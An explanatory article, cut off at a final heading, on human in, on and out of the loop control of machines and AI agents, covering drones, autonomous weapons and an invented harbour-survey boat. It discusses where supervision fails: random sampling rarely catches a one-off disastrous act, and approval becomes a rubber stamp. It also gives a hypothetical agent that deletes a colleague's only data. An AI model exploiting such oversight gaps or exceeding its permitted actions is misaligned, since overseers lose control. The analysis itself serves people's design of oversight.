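# Human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop: who controls a machine's programming, piloting, supervision and learning

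## Three control roles and four processes

"Human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop" are names for how much control a person keeps over an automated system. A person in the loop has full and permanent control of a process, which does not go forward without them. A person on the loop has partial, intermittent control; the process runs by itself, and they can correct or stop it. People out of the loop have delegated the process to the machine, and nobody acts on it while it runs. Robotics engineers use these names for manipulators and aircraft, armed forces and human rights lawyers use them for drones and weapons, and software developers use them for agents. Agents are AI systems that pursue a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites.

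The definitions depend on which process is meant, and much of the confusion around the terms comes from not naming it. What a machine does depends on the rules somebody gave it, who or what is choosing its actions, whether anyone steps in, and how much it has changed since it left the factory. A person can control one of these without controlling the others. Most drivers, for example, steer their cars but have never seen the software inside.

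### The control loop

A control loop is a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and observing the result. A room thermostat runs one of the simplest. Suppose someone has set it to 20 °C with a margin of half a degree either way. The sensor reads 19.2 °C, which is below the lower limit of 19.5 °C, so the thermostat switches the heating on. The sensor keeps measuring as the room warms. When it reads 20.6 °C, above the upper limit of 20.5 °C, the thermostat switches the heating off. The room then cools, and the cycle starts again.

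Observation makes this a loop, because the result of each action shows up in the next reading. The thermostat can therefore make up for an open window without any information about windows. A timer that runs the heating from six to eight every morning has no loop, because it receives no information about the room's temperature.

In control engineers' notation, the machine takes a measurement y(t) at time t and applies a rule π to it, which yields an action u(t) = π(y(t)). The action, along with everything else happening in the world, leads to a new state, from which the machine takes its next measurement, y(t+1). *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) matches these terms to those of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A "control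 law" in control engineering is a "policy" in reinforcement learning, a "control input" is an "action", and a "measurement" is an "observation". A thermostat and a neural network that flies a drone apply very different rules, but both follow the same cycle.

### The four processes

The symbols also show where a person can come in.

Programming means fixing the machine's rules, goals and limits before it acts. Whoever chose π, the 20 degrees and the half-degree margin did the programming. Piloting means choosing and carrying out the machine's actions u(t) while it operates. The thermostat pilots the boiler, but a resident who switches it on by hand whenever she feels cold is piloting it herself.

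Supervision, short for supervision of piloting, means watching how the machine is piloted in order to correct or stop it. A resident who hears the boiler running on a July night and goes down to look is supervising. She is still only supervising if she turns it off, but if she then runs it by hand for the rest of the week, that is a takeover, meaning that piloting has passed from the machine to her.

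Learning means changing the machine's behaviour through data, feedback or experience. An ordinary thermostat does not learn. One that records when the house is empty and adjusts its schedule to match replaces its rule π with a new rule π′, so a reading of 19.2 °C that turned the heating on last Thursday may not do so this Thursday. Programming can also change π, but then someone states the new rule, whereas a learned rule may never have been stated by anyone.

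### The grid

Three roles in each of four processes make twelve cells.

| Process | Person in the loop | Person on the loop | Person out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | An operator enters every command in a robot arm's routine for unscrewing a nut | A coding agent draws up its own plan for a task; the developer can amend the plan before work starts | An agent writes the instructions for a second agent and starts it; nobody reads them |
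| Piloting | A bolting robot goes on to its next step only after an operator has validated the last one | An autopilot flies the aircraft; the pilot gives it a new heading or altitude now and then | A missile steers itself to the target after release |
| Supervision | A safety driver watches a test car's driving for the whole trip | A warehouse worker looks through a robot's camera when the robot signals that it is stuck | A monitoring program checks a neural network's commands to an aircraft and replaces unsafe ones |
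| Learning | Engineers retrain a fault detector, and the new version goes into use only after one of them approves it | A spam filter adapts to incoming mail; its user can move a message back to correct it | A video site's recommender adjusts after every click; nobody reviews the changes |

The bolting robot comes from *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025). After a fault, its operator can have a step repeated or take manual control, but even when all goes well, the robot waits for approval at the end of each step. A point where the machine must wait for a person's consent is called an approval gate. A person can therefore be in the loop of piloting without manually controlling the machine, although usage is not settled. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reserves "in the loop" for constant, uninterrupted physical control.

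Which cell is practical depends a lot on pace. Hobbs and Li consider it suitable for a person to approve every action when decisions are discrete and far apart, as in trajectory planning, because the person has time to evaluate the machine's recommendations. They put the person on the loop when human decisions may come too slowly, and out of the loop when regular communication with an operator is impossible.

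A gated update is a change produced by learning that takes effect only after a person approves it or it passes a predefined test. If an engineer approves each update, a person is in the loop of learning. If updates only have to pass an automatic test, nobody is in that loop, and any remaining human control lies in the programming, with the person who wrote the test.

Picking one cell from each row gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible patterns. Not all of them are sensible, because the rows depend on one another. For example, a person with the authority to correct the piloting is only nominally on the loop if they have no camera, alarm or log to show them when it needs correcting.

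### What the roles mean for supervision

Of the four processes, supervision needs the most explanation of the roles, because many people take "on the loop" to mean simply "supervising". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means knowing the state of the system, its surroundings, the risks and the available interventions. Intervention requires the opportunity, ability and resources to stop, override or modify what the machine is doing. Supervision needs both, so a person who can watch the machine but can't intervene isn't supervising it.

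A person in the loop of supervision watches the machine the whole time. On a strict reading, the machine has to stop when they look away, because a process with a person in the loop does not continue without them.

A person on the loop of supervision checks only some of the machine's actions, either in response to an alert or by sampling. The two methods catch different faults. Someone who checks a random one in twenty actions has a 5% chance of seeing a fault that happens once, and about a 40% chance of seeing at least one instance of a fault that occurs in ten separate actions (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Sampling therefore suits errors that repeat, but it is nearly useless against a single disastrous act. An alert can catch such an act only if somebody foresaw that kind of act and wrote an alert for it, so the quality of supervision depends on earlier programming.

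When people are out of the loop of supervision, another machine supervises. Aerospace engineers have a standard design for this called run-time assurance. Hobbs and Li describe it as a simple monitor that engineers fully understand, placed after a controller too complicated to verify, such as a neural network. The monitor checks each command before it takes effect and modifies any that would break a safety constraint.

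The complicated controller can also be a human being. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service on F-16 fighters since autumn 2014, tracks the aircraft's position relative to the ground while the pilot flies. If a crash is close and a human pilot would already have pulled up, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and climbs with a 5g pull. According to Hobbs and Li, it has saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. It uses no machine learning. On the grid, this F-16 has a person in the loop of piloting and a machine in charge of supervision, while most discussions of human control are about the reverse arrangement.

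Some software developers have started to hand over some supervision as well. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) studied developers' public discussions on Reddit and found that some use other agents to do part of the checking of a coding agent's work.

### What "on the loop" usually means

Outside a grid like this one, people rarely name the process, and the everyday terms stand for combinations of roles and processes. In an article on overseeing automated systems, Immanuel Barshi considers a person in the loop when they control the machine directly and on the loop when they supervise the automation without direct control. In the robotics article *Trusted Autonomy*, a machine with a human on the loop receives information, evaluates it, decides and begins to act, and the supervisor can veto the action or stop it. The practitioners interviewed in *Generative AI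 for trustworthy systems* (2026) talk in much the same way. Nearly all keep a human in the loop now, and many expect to move to oversight without direct control. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in a system grows.

In the grid's terms, "on the loop" usually means that the machine pilots and a person supervises. The phrase doesn't specify who wrote the machine's rules or whether they have changed since last month. Suppose two patrol drones each have an operator who can call them back. Engineers wrote and froze one drone's software three years ago, while the other drone adjusts how it recognizes intruders after every flight. Both operators are on the loop in the everyday sense, but their jobs are quite different. The phrase also doesn't specify whether an operator watches the whole flight or sits in the next room until an alarm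 sounds.

Whether a human is in the loop depends on which loop is meant. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot finds a radar track, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile, which flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar, picks up the track and works out an intercept. The human is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, and out of it if the loop is the guidance. The grid resolves this ambiguity if one also specifies the machine. For the missile, choosing the target is part of programming, because it sets the goal before the missile acts. A person is in the loop for that choice, but out of the loop for piloting the missile after release. For the fighter aircraft, the pilot's release of the missile is part of piloting.

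### A harbour-survey boat

This invented example involves all four processes. A port authority owns a small uncrewed boat that measures the harbour's depth by sonar, so that dredging crews can see where silt has built up. A surveyor runs the boat from a cabin on the quay.

Before each trip she draws the survey area on a chart and enters the limits: no faster than 4 knots, at least 30 metres from any vessel, at least 5 metres from floating debris, and back to the dock after 60 seconds without a radio signal. The boat cannot leave until she confirms every setting, so she is in the loop of programming. Once under way, the boat steers itself along parallel lines and finds its own path around moored ships. She can drag a line elsewhere on the chart or halt the boat, which puts her on the loop of piloting. She watches the camera picture and the chart for the whole trip, and the boat stops unless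 she presses a button once a minute, so she is in the loop of supervision.

The last process is learning. The camera software classifies floating objects as vessels or debris. Each winter the supplier retrains it on the past year's recordings, and the port's engineer runs the new version on a set of test films. Because no new version goes onto the boat until he approves it, this is a gated update, with a person in the loop of learning.

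The port could change that one cell by buying an upgrade. Every night, the boat would retrain its camera software on the day's recordings, using its own earlier classifications as the correct answers, and install the result by morning without anyone reviewing it. People would then be out of the loop of learning, but the rest of the arrangement, including the chart, the limits and the button, would stay the same.

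A few kayaks sit low in the water, and the software classifies them as driftwood. That night it trains on them as examples of driftwood. The next day it misclassifies a few more, and after some weeks the boat passes 6 metres from a kayaker.

The boat has broken no rule, because it may pass as close as 5 metres to debris. The surveyor's limits are unchanged, and she is as much in the loop of programming as before, but the 30-metre limit no longer protects kayaks because the boundary between "vessel" and "debris" has moved. Supervising the boat has also become harder, because her two years of watching it taught her where the old software tended to go wrong. She expects the boat to turn 30 metres from the kayak. At 4 knots, or about 2 metres a second, it takes about 12 seconds to get from there to 6 metres away, and in that time she has to realise that it isn't going to turn and stop it. If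 there is an inquiry, the engineer cannot produce a version of the software that he approved.

Anyone at the port who called the boat "human on the loop" before the upgrade can still correctly call it that in everyday usage.

### Where the terms came from

The idea of a person supervising a partly autonomous machine goes back at least to 1967, when William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an article on the supervisory control of remote manipulation. In the 1970s Sheridan and his colleagues were working on manipulators for the sea bed. Human divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety, and nobody knew how to build a fully autonomous robot for one-off jobs under water, so adding a modest computer to a remote-controlled arm seemed practical. In direct teleoperation the person's own movements drive the arm. In what Sheridan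 called supervisory control, the computer runs the arm by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and sometimes operates it directly or reprograms it. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critical history of the loop image, describes the drawing that accompanied this definition as possibly one of the earliest to show a loop. The drawing starts with a circuit of sensor and actuator and extends it to include a human.

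In one experimental system from the same laboratory, the operator taught the arm to take a nut off a bolt by pressing buttons to enter a string of commands, which were to grasp the nut, turn it half a revolution and pull. If the arm met more than a set force when it pulled, the nut was still on the thread and the program went back for another turn; otherwise, the nut was free. Once the commands were entered, the operator could let the routine run, and could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing stop.

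The difference between asking for consent and allowing an objection also dates from this work. A blog history of the terms, *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?*, describes the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. At level five, the computer picks an action but needs the person's approval to carry it out (an approval gate). At level six, it tells the person what it has picked and goes ahead unless they object in time (a veto window).

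"On the loop" appears some thirty years later in the US Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047*, dated 18 May 2009. It is unclear whether the Air Force coined the phrase. The passage concerns the military decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which the planners expected computers to complete in micro- or nanoseconds by 2047. They wrote that humans would increasingly move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", meaning "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". Speed and staffing were both motives. One of the plan's first steps was to have one crew control several aircraft, which the planners expected to cut the number of operators needed for transit flights by up to 40%.

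The same page of the plan also covers programming, which later quotations of the sentence tend to omit. The US Air Force wanted the systems' programming to be based on human intent, and wanted people to remain able to override a system or change its level of autonomy instantly during a mission. The page therefore covers programming, piloting and supervision, but not learning. The Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) has since superseded the plan.

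*Losing Humanity* (2012) brought the three-way split to a wide public. Human Rights Watch wrote the report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, a robotic weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With humans out of the loop, it does so without any human input or interaction. The split was already in use, since the report says that robotic weapons "are often divided" in this way, though many later accounts credit Human Rights Watch with inventing it.

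Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision is so limited that the human is in effect out of the loop, whatever the official description. This condition matters more than the definitions. A footnote quotes Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer and a proponent of such weapons, who held that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". All three definitions concern selecting targets and using force, which belong to piloting and its supervision, so a weapon that retrained itself between missions could fall under any of them.

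### Two published schemes beside the grid

The originator of the division into programming, piloting, supervision and learning is unknown. Two published schemes largely overlap with it but differ in instructive ways.

Sheridan then divided the supervisor's job into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Park and colleagues describe how these connect. Planning means understanding the process and what the system can do, and setting goals, constraints and a strategy. Teaching means turning the plan into instructions, and monitoring means checking whether the work goes as intended. Intervening means revising the instructions or taking more direct control. Learning means reflecting afterwards on events and decisions to plan better. An inner cycle leads from intervening back to teaching, and an outer one leads from intervening through learning to a new plan.

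Planning and teaching make up programming on the grid. Monitoring and intervening make up supervision, and an intervention that goes as far as direct control is a takeover. Sheridan's list has no separate function for piloting because the machine does it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) says the human functions "bracket the automated execution".

"Learn" means different things in Sheridan's scheme and in the grid. In Sheridan's scheme the person learns and the machine stays the same, which was a fair description of an undersea arm. The grid's learning row is about changes in the machine. With coding agents the two kinds of learning are connected, as Park and colleagues' own study illustrates. They watched 19 experienced developers work on their own tasks with their usual agents for about 40 minutes each, then had them draw how they supervise the agent. Sheridan's five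 functions became seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. In the last stage, developers turn guidance they keep having to repeat into material the agent can reuse. The agent then behaves differently next time because of what the developer has learned, which counts on the grid as learning with a person in the loop.

The other scheme is French and military. The armed forces' joint doctrine centre, the CICDE, sorts systems into four classes, which France's Defence Ethics Committee reprinted in its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021). The classes turn on who pilots, who monitors, and whether the machine can alter its own programming. Set out by process, they look like this:

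| Class | Programming | Piloting | Supervision | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | Not specified | In the loop: a crew does every task from a distance | In the loop | Not specified |
| Supervised | Not specified | On the loop: basic tasks run automatically, a person decides the high-level ones | In the loop: an operator monitors constantly | Not specified |
| Semi-autonomous | In the loop: people define rules and mission | Out of the loop, or on it while a link lets commanders change or halt the mission | On the loop: reports may come during the mission | No change to the programming without a person |
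| Fully autonomous | People write the first version, which the machine may then modify | Out of the loop | Nobody can control the machine or turn it off | Out of the loop |

The centre gives the Reaper, a large drone flown by a crew on the ground, as an example of a remotely operated system, and an aircraft's automatic pilot as an example of a supervised system. Basic tasks include navigation, observation and aiming. High-level tasks, which a supervised system leaves to the operator, include choosing the target and using the weapon. A semi-autonomous system carries out both kinds of task by itself, within strict limits of space and time, usually on orders received before the mission. If its radio link breaks unexpectedly, it must follow the last orders it received, which may be to return or stand by. The survey boat's 60-second rule serves the same purpose.

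These classes come closer to the grid than Sheridan's functions do, because they take into account whether the machine can change itself. But they still form a single scale, and each level combines several processes. A fully autonomous system, by definition, can rewrite its own programming and is not subordinate to the chain of command, so nobody can deactivate it. A system can have one of these properties without the other. The survey boat that retrains itself every night can be neither semi-autonomous, since it alters its own programming without a person, nor fully autonomous, since the surveyor can stop it at any time.

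## The case for a person who approves each consequential act

One view is that a machine should not carry out a consequential act, such as killing someone or destroying something irreplaceable, until a person has decided on that particular act. On the grid, this puts a person in the loop of piloting for those acts, usually through an approval gate, and lets the machine do the rest by itself.

A soldier can fire a Claymore mine, which throws fragments in one direction, by remote control, or rig it with a tripwire so that the victim sets it off. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) explains that the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 already prohibits anti-personnel mines that victims set off, but not those that a soldier detonates on command. Only remote control lets the soldier look at who is coming before deciding whether to detonate the mine.

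### Who holds the view

Campaigners on weapons make this case most fully. Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises how states develop and use weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Article 36 (2016) bases it on two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts them, with no real awareness of what is going on, is not in control.

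Human Rights Watch also wants people to control individual attacks, not only whole operations. Its report *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that inherently operate without meaningful human control. The treaty would regulate other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where and how long they operate.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) partly agrees. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) maintains that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine process. But the ICRC does not ask for a person to approve every strike. Its 2021 position would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those used against people, and would allow others within limits on targets, duration, area and scale, with a supervisor able to intervene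 in time. A ship's gun could therefore shoot down incoming missiles with a person on the loop, but a person would still have to choose any human target.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, sort tasks by risk. They would let a machine handle data input or basic customer support by itself. In content moderation it could propose decisions under human supervision, and in surgical robots and weapons it could only support a person who makes the final decision. For agents, the obvious point to require a person's approval is before any action that nobody can undo. An agent tidying a company's files might read, draft and rename without approval, but need consent before it erases a backup or pays an invoice.

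### Judgement

One argument for human approval is that some decisions depend on the details of the moment. A commander, for example, has to decide whether somebody is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A rule written beforehand can cover only the situations its writer foresaw. In other situations the machine applies the rule anyway, whereas a person may notice that it does not fit. Human Rights Watch calls this ability "prudential judgment", the application of broad principles and past experience to a particular case, and concludes that a person should decide at the time.

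Policing a demonstration is a good example. According to Human Rights Watch, protesters may carry gas masks, helmets or mock weapons as part of their message, and they may push and shove without being violent. Somebody who throws a punch may be defending himself. To tell these cases from real threats, an officer draws on the history of the protest, people's manner and the general atmosphere, and can talk to the people involved before using force.

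The weak point is the premise about rules. Training can make a machine sensitive to cues that nobody ever wrote down, so a trained system is not limited to what its makers foresaw in quite the way a list of instructions is. Human Rights Watch replies that such a system is still limited by its training data, and considers it implausible that machines will ever manage these tasks. Not everyone sympathetic to the view relies on that forecast. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, allow that more refined weapons might in theory meet legal requirements that present ones fail. Cottier (2023), in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, accepts that a well-designed weapon could distinguish military from civilian targets, but reserves proportionality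 for human judgement because it depends more on values than on numbers.

The advocacy group Article 36 makes an argument that doesn't depend on predicting how capable machines will become. The law of armed conflict addresses human beings. It requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to verify the objective, weigh the advantage in the circumstances at the time, and call the attack off if necessary. A machine that fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is carrying out a process whose results a commander has anticipated, not applying that law. Article 36 therefore concludes that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement, however capable it is.

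This argument rests on what the law presupposes, so it would lose its force if states changed the law. It also requires a judgement for each attack rather than each shot, because a single attack can involve several uses of force against several objects. Article 36 worries that armed forces will stretch the word "attack" until one approval covers an operation lasting days.

### Dignity

The argument from dignity would hold even if machines never made a mistake. Every human being has inherent worth, and whether a killing respects that worth depends on how someone reaches the decision as well as on the result. A machine cannot take that worth into account because it does not understand the value of a life or what its loss means. People who leave the decision to a machine therefore treat the victim as an object, even when a human would have chosen the same target.

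Human Rights Watch (2024) quotes Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who wrote that people targeted in this way "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". He objected partly to the timing, because developers reduce people to data points long before an attack, when no particular life is at stake, and nobody considers the individual at the moment of the attack. Taddeo and Blanchard point out that better technology would not help, because the objection is to delegating the decision at all.

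*Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (Stop Killer Robots, 2022) extends the argument beyond weapons. It uses "digital dehumanisation" for any process that reduces people to data and then acts on the data in ways that harm them. This could include a benefits office letting software refuse claims. The paper concedes that automated decisions about people are not always a problem, so the argument needs a further test to identify which ones are.

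A harder problem is that people, too, often kill without considering the individual. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates may never learn who was there. Human Rights Watch concedes that soldiers and police officers violate rights, sometimes egregiously, but replies that people are at least capable of respecting those rights. If that capacity is what matters, requiring a person's approval protects dignity only when the approver has a real chance to use it.

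The argument also doesn't apply to objects, because nobody's dignity suffers when a gun destroys a missile or an agent erases a database. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) makes this distinction. Its ethical concerns might rule out autonomous weapons against people altogether, but would restrict those against objects according to the danger to human life.

### Accountability

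Suppose an autonomous weapon unlawfully kills a group of civilians. No court can usefully punish the weapon, which cannot suffer, be deterred or form an intention. The operator did not choose the target, so he escapes direct liability. International criminal law holds commanders responsible for others' crimes only if they could have prevented or punished them, and in most cases the weapon's commander could have done neither. Human Rights Watch calls the result an accountability gap. If the operator had to choose when the weapon fired, a court could examine what he knew when he made that decision.

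Human Rights Watch adds in its 2016 memorandum that if the law required meaningful human control, a commander could be criminally liable for using a weapon without it, even if no one was harmed.

The gap could also be closed without an approval gate. Cottier wants it to be possible to link a weapon's unlawful acts to the people who designed, manufactured, programmed or deployed it, and ultimately to the state that used it, which would give victims somebody to hold responsible. A gate has the advantage of tying one person to each act, but that may be the wrong person. Human Rights Watch itself sees obstacles to convicting operators for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand. An approver's signature does not establish fault if they had no way of knowing that the recommendation was wrong.

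### What a real approval requires

All three arguments therefore depend on what the approver is able to do. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) recounts *+972 Magazine*'s reporting on Lavender, target-recommendation software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Lavender reportedly generated tens of thousands of names of suspected members of armed groups. Intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, often checking only that the target was male, although they knew that some of the identifications were wrong. One officer said he added nothing beyond a rubber stamp. According to these reports, a person approved each name but exercised hardly any of the judgement that approval is supposed to ensure.

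Human Rights Watch holds that a decision-maker needs training, information, time and suitable procedures. Article 36 specifies that the person must know what the attack is meant to achieve and avoid, what the weapon will treat as a target, how it will apply force, and what is in the area, including civilians. These facts may come from many people and machines, but one informed judgement must take them all into account. They also go out of date, so an approval given long before the act is worth less. In equally complex environments, control decreases when the weapon operates independently over a larger area or for longer.

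A competent approver must know when to doubt the machine. An interface may make a guess based on incomplete data look as certain as a well-founded result, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The approver must also have the authority to refuse. In Liu and Xu's example, a physician who disputes a diagnostic system's conclusion must be able to change it, and the changed diagnosis must take effect.

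"Meaningful human control" includes these conditions and others. Article 36 also wants the technology to be predictable, reliable and transparent. It wants a person to be able to intervene in time if the system runs for long, and accountability to extend from the commander to the people who produce the technology and supply the information. These requirements cover programming and supervision on the grid, as well as piloting.

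Critics say "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 answers that it chose the word to mark a threshold that states still have to define, and that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until they did. The United States and Israel have preferred "appropriate human judgment". Human Rights Watch thinks this phrase may be weaker, because "control" is more likely to include the power to reverse a machine's decision.

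Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose filling in the definition with "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks. The "then" part specifies the kind of shared control the law should require for that use. Only some combinations would require approval of each target.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, gave meaningful human control a more general definition in 2018. According to Liu and Xu, the two philosophers started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Under that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it is the person's own and recognises and responds to reasons. For example, a speeding driver who would have braked for a child is responsible for speeding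 in a way that a driver having a seizure is not.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions on a system of people and machines, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts change so that those people would have reason to want something else, the system should behave differently. Tracing requires that at least one identifiable person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that they are answerable for its effects.

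Neither condition requires a person to approve each act. The harbour-survey boat met both before its upgrade, although nobody approved its turns. It kept 30 metres away from kayaks because the surveyor wanted paddlers to be safe, and both she and the engineer who had tested the software understood how it behaved and could answer for it. After weeks of retraining itself, the boat treated kayaks as driftwood, so it no longer tracked her reason for the limit. It also failed the tracing condition, because nobody understood the version that was running.

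Adding an approval gate would not necessarily fix this. If the boat prompted her to confirm "pass debris at 6 metres?" without showing a picture, she would press "yes" and the kayaker would be no safer. Likewise, the officer in the Lavender reports who checks only the target's sex contributes little to tracking and understands too little to satisfy tracing. This version of meaningful human control is therefore stricter than an approval gate in some cases and more permissive in others. It requires approval of an individual act only when people cannot otherwise rely on the system to follow human reasons, or when nobody could answer for the act without having considered it.

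### Acts that are too fast or too many

Some acts leave no time for approval. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 6 kilometres in 20 seconds, and a sailor who had to study each missile before the ship's guns fired might lose the ship. People who favour approval can reply that shooting down a missile doesn't need it, because the target is not a person, so dignity is not at stake, and there is little context to judge. The ICRC notes that militaries mostly use such defensive weapons where civilians are absent, with an operator who can cancel or suspend an attack.

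That reply does not work for fast attacks on people, where holders of the view would slow the machine down. The British Army has tried out a targeting system called ASGARD, which its backers say cuts the time from finding a target to striking it from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that an army which chooses to work at this pace cannot then plead lack of time for failing to check its targets. The law requires precautions that are feasible in the circumstances, but an attacker should not be able to use circumstances it created as an excuse. This argument is convincing when the attacker chooses to hurry, but less so when an enemy sets the pace, and Cottier records the fear among military powers that those who hold back will be left behind. If an armed force can neither slow a system down nor supply the judgement, holders of the view can still reply that it should not deploy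 the system. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place.

The number of names an army can review depends partly on its staff. Reviewing 10,000 names takes about 56 hours at 20 seconds each. At half an hour each, it takes 5,000 hours, or about a month's work for 30 reviewers. An army that wants real approvals can hire the reviewers or nominate fewer targets. If it approves the names in batches instead, it faces Article 36's objection to stretching the word "attack".

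A software developer whose agent takes hundreds of small steps an hour has a better case against approving each one. The developer could approve only the consequential ones, but somebody has to define "consequential" in advance, and the machine then has to apply that definition to cases its author did not foresee. For instance, an agent allowed to delete temporary files might delete a folder named "temp" that holds the only copy of a colleague's data. The argument from judgement, that rules written in advance miss such cases, applies equally to the rule for when to ask a person.

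## The case for a person who watches and can intervene

A developer whose agent takes hundreds of steps an hour can let it run without approving any of them, follow what it does, and correct or stop it when something looks wrong. The agent is then piloting, and she is on the loop. This is supervisory control, which Sheridan described for undersea arms. Murphy (2019), in *Telesystems*, slides for her robotics textbook, points out that sometimes a supervisor learns only that nothing has happened.

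Supporters of on-the-loop control prefer it to having a person approve every act, even when there is time for approval. They argue that machines pilot faster and more steadily than people in normal conditions, but that people handle unusual situations better. They also want to save labour, since a person who does not have to approve every act can supervise several machines.

### Routine work and exceptions

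The argument has a long history in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed what people do better and what machines do better. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reworks the list around uncertainty.

Keeping an aircraft on its heading, altitude and speed means measuring how far it has strayed and correcting the difference, as a thermostat does with temperature. A computer can make the correction within microseconds. Human muscles lag by about half a second, and people find it very hard to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes. Driverless mining trucks follow the same line so exactly that engineers have to program some variation into their routes to prevent ruts that trouble human drivers.

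People have the advantage when the situation is unclear. After a US Airways jet lost its engines in 2009, the captain had to decide whether to try for a nearby airport or ditch in the Hudson River. He imagined how each attempt would go and chose the river. Meanwhile, the aircraft's computers calculated the best gliding speed and adjusted the pitch, which pilots find difficult to do by hand. Cummings thinks computers are poorly suited to decisions like the captain's because planning software uses only the variables its designers identified. Advocates of approval make the same complaint about rules written beforehand, but supporters of supervisory control conclude only that a person should step in when such a case arises.

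In *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, Li (2019) points out that a robot can check for itself whether it has grasped an object, but even surgeons may disagree about whether an operation was the right one. Li therefore wants human experts to make the critical decisions in such work while robots carry out more and more of it. In *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, which concerns the design of agents, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib argue that real systems of people and AI do not stay at one level of autonomy, and that their effectiveness depends on how and when the operator intervenes.

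### From manual piloting to supervision

Several arrangements fall between piloting a machine by hand and supervising it. In teleoperation, a person operates a machine from a distance and sees its surroundings through its sensors. In the simplest form, the person controls every movement, and the machine at most keeps itself stable. Cummings gives robotic surgery as an example, because the surgeon guides the instruments directly.

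In shared control, a person and a machine pilot at the same time. The person usually decides where to go, and the machine handles quick reactions such as avoiding obstacles. Crandall and Goodrich programmed a small wheeled robot to work this way in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*. It has a ring of 16 sonars, which measure distance by sound. When the operator pushes a joystick, the robot treats that direction as a proposal and checks the seven sonars that point closest to it. Each sonar counts for its own direction if it detects nothing within 65 inches (about 1.65 metres), and against it if it detects an obstacle within 40 inches (about a metre). If the nearest obstacle is between those distances, the sonar has no effect.

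The robot then adds everything up as arrows of different lengths:

d = 1.4 m u + Σ vᵢeᵢ

Here u is the operator's direction and m is how hard they push. Each eᵢ is a sonar's direction, and vᵢ is its vote, which ranges from −0.8 to 1. The robot heads along d unless a final check predicts that this course will soon take it outside the area its sonars show to be clear. In that case, the robot rejects the course and has to start from a different proposal.

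Crandall and Goodrich can change how much the person does by changing only where u comes from. When u comes from the joystick, the person and the robot share control. In another mode, the operator places symbols on a map for goals, directions and places to avoid, and the robot calculates u from them. If u always points straight ahead, the robot wanders by itself.

In traded control, the person and the machine take turns. Murphy's example is NavLab, an experimental car from Carnegie Mellon University that crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego in the 1990s. It steered itself for about 98% of the way while people worked the throttle and brakes. People also took over the steering, as planned, for tasks such as getting on and off the interstate.

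Under supervision, the machine does the piloting unless something goes wrong. Li distinguishes four levels. At the lowest, a person sets a goal and the robot adjusts only its own state to reach it, as cruise control holds a speed. The robot performs simple tasks at the second level and specialist tasks at the third, both under continuous supervision. At the highest, nobody watches continuously, and the robot consults an expert when its software indicates that it should.

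### How many machines one person can manage

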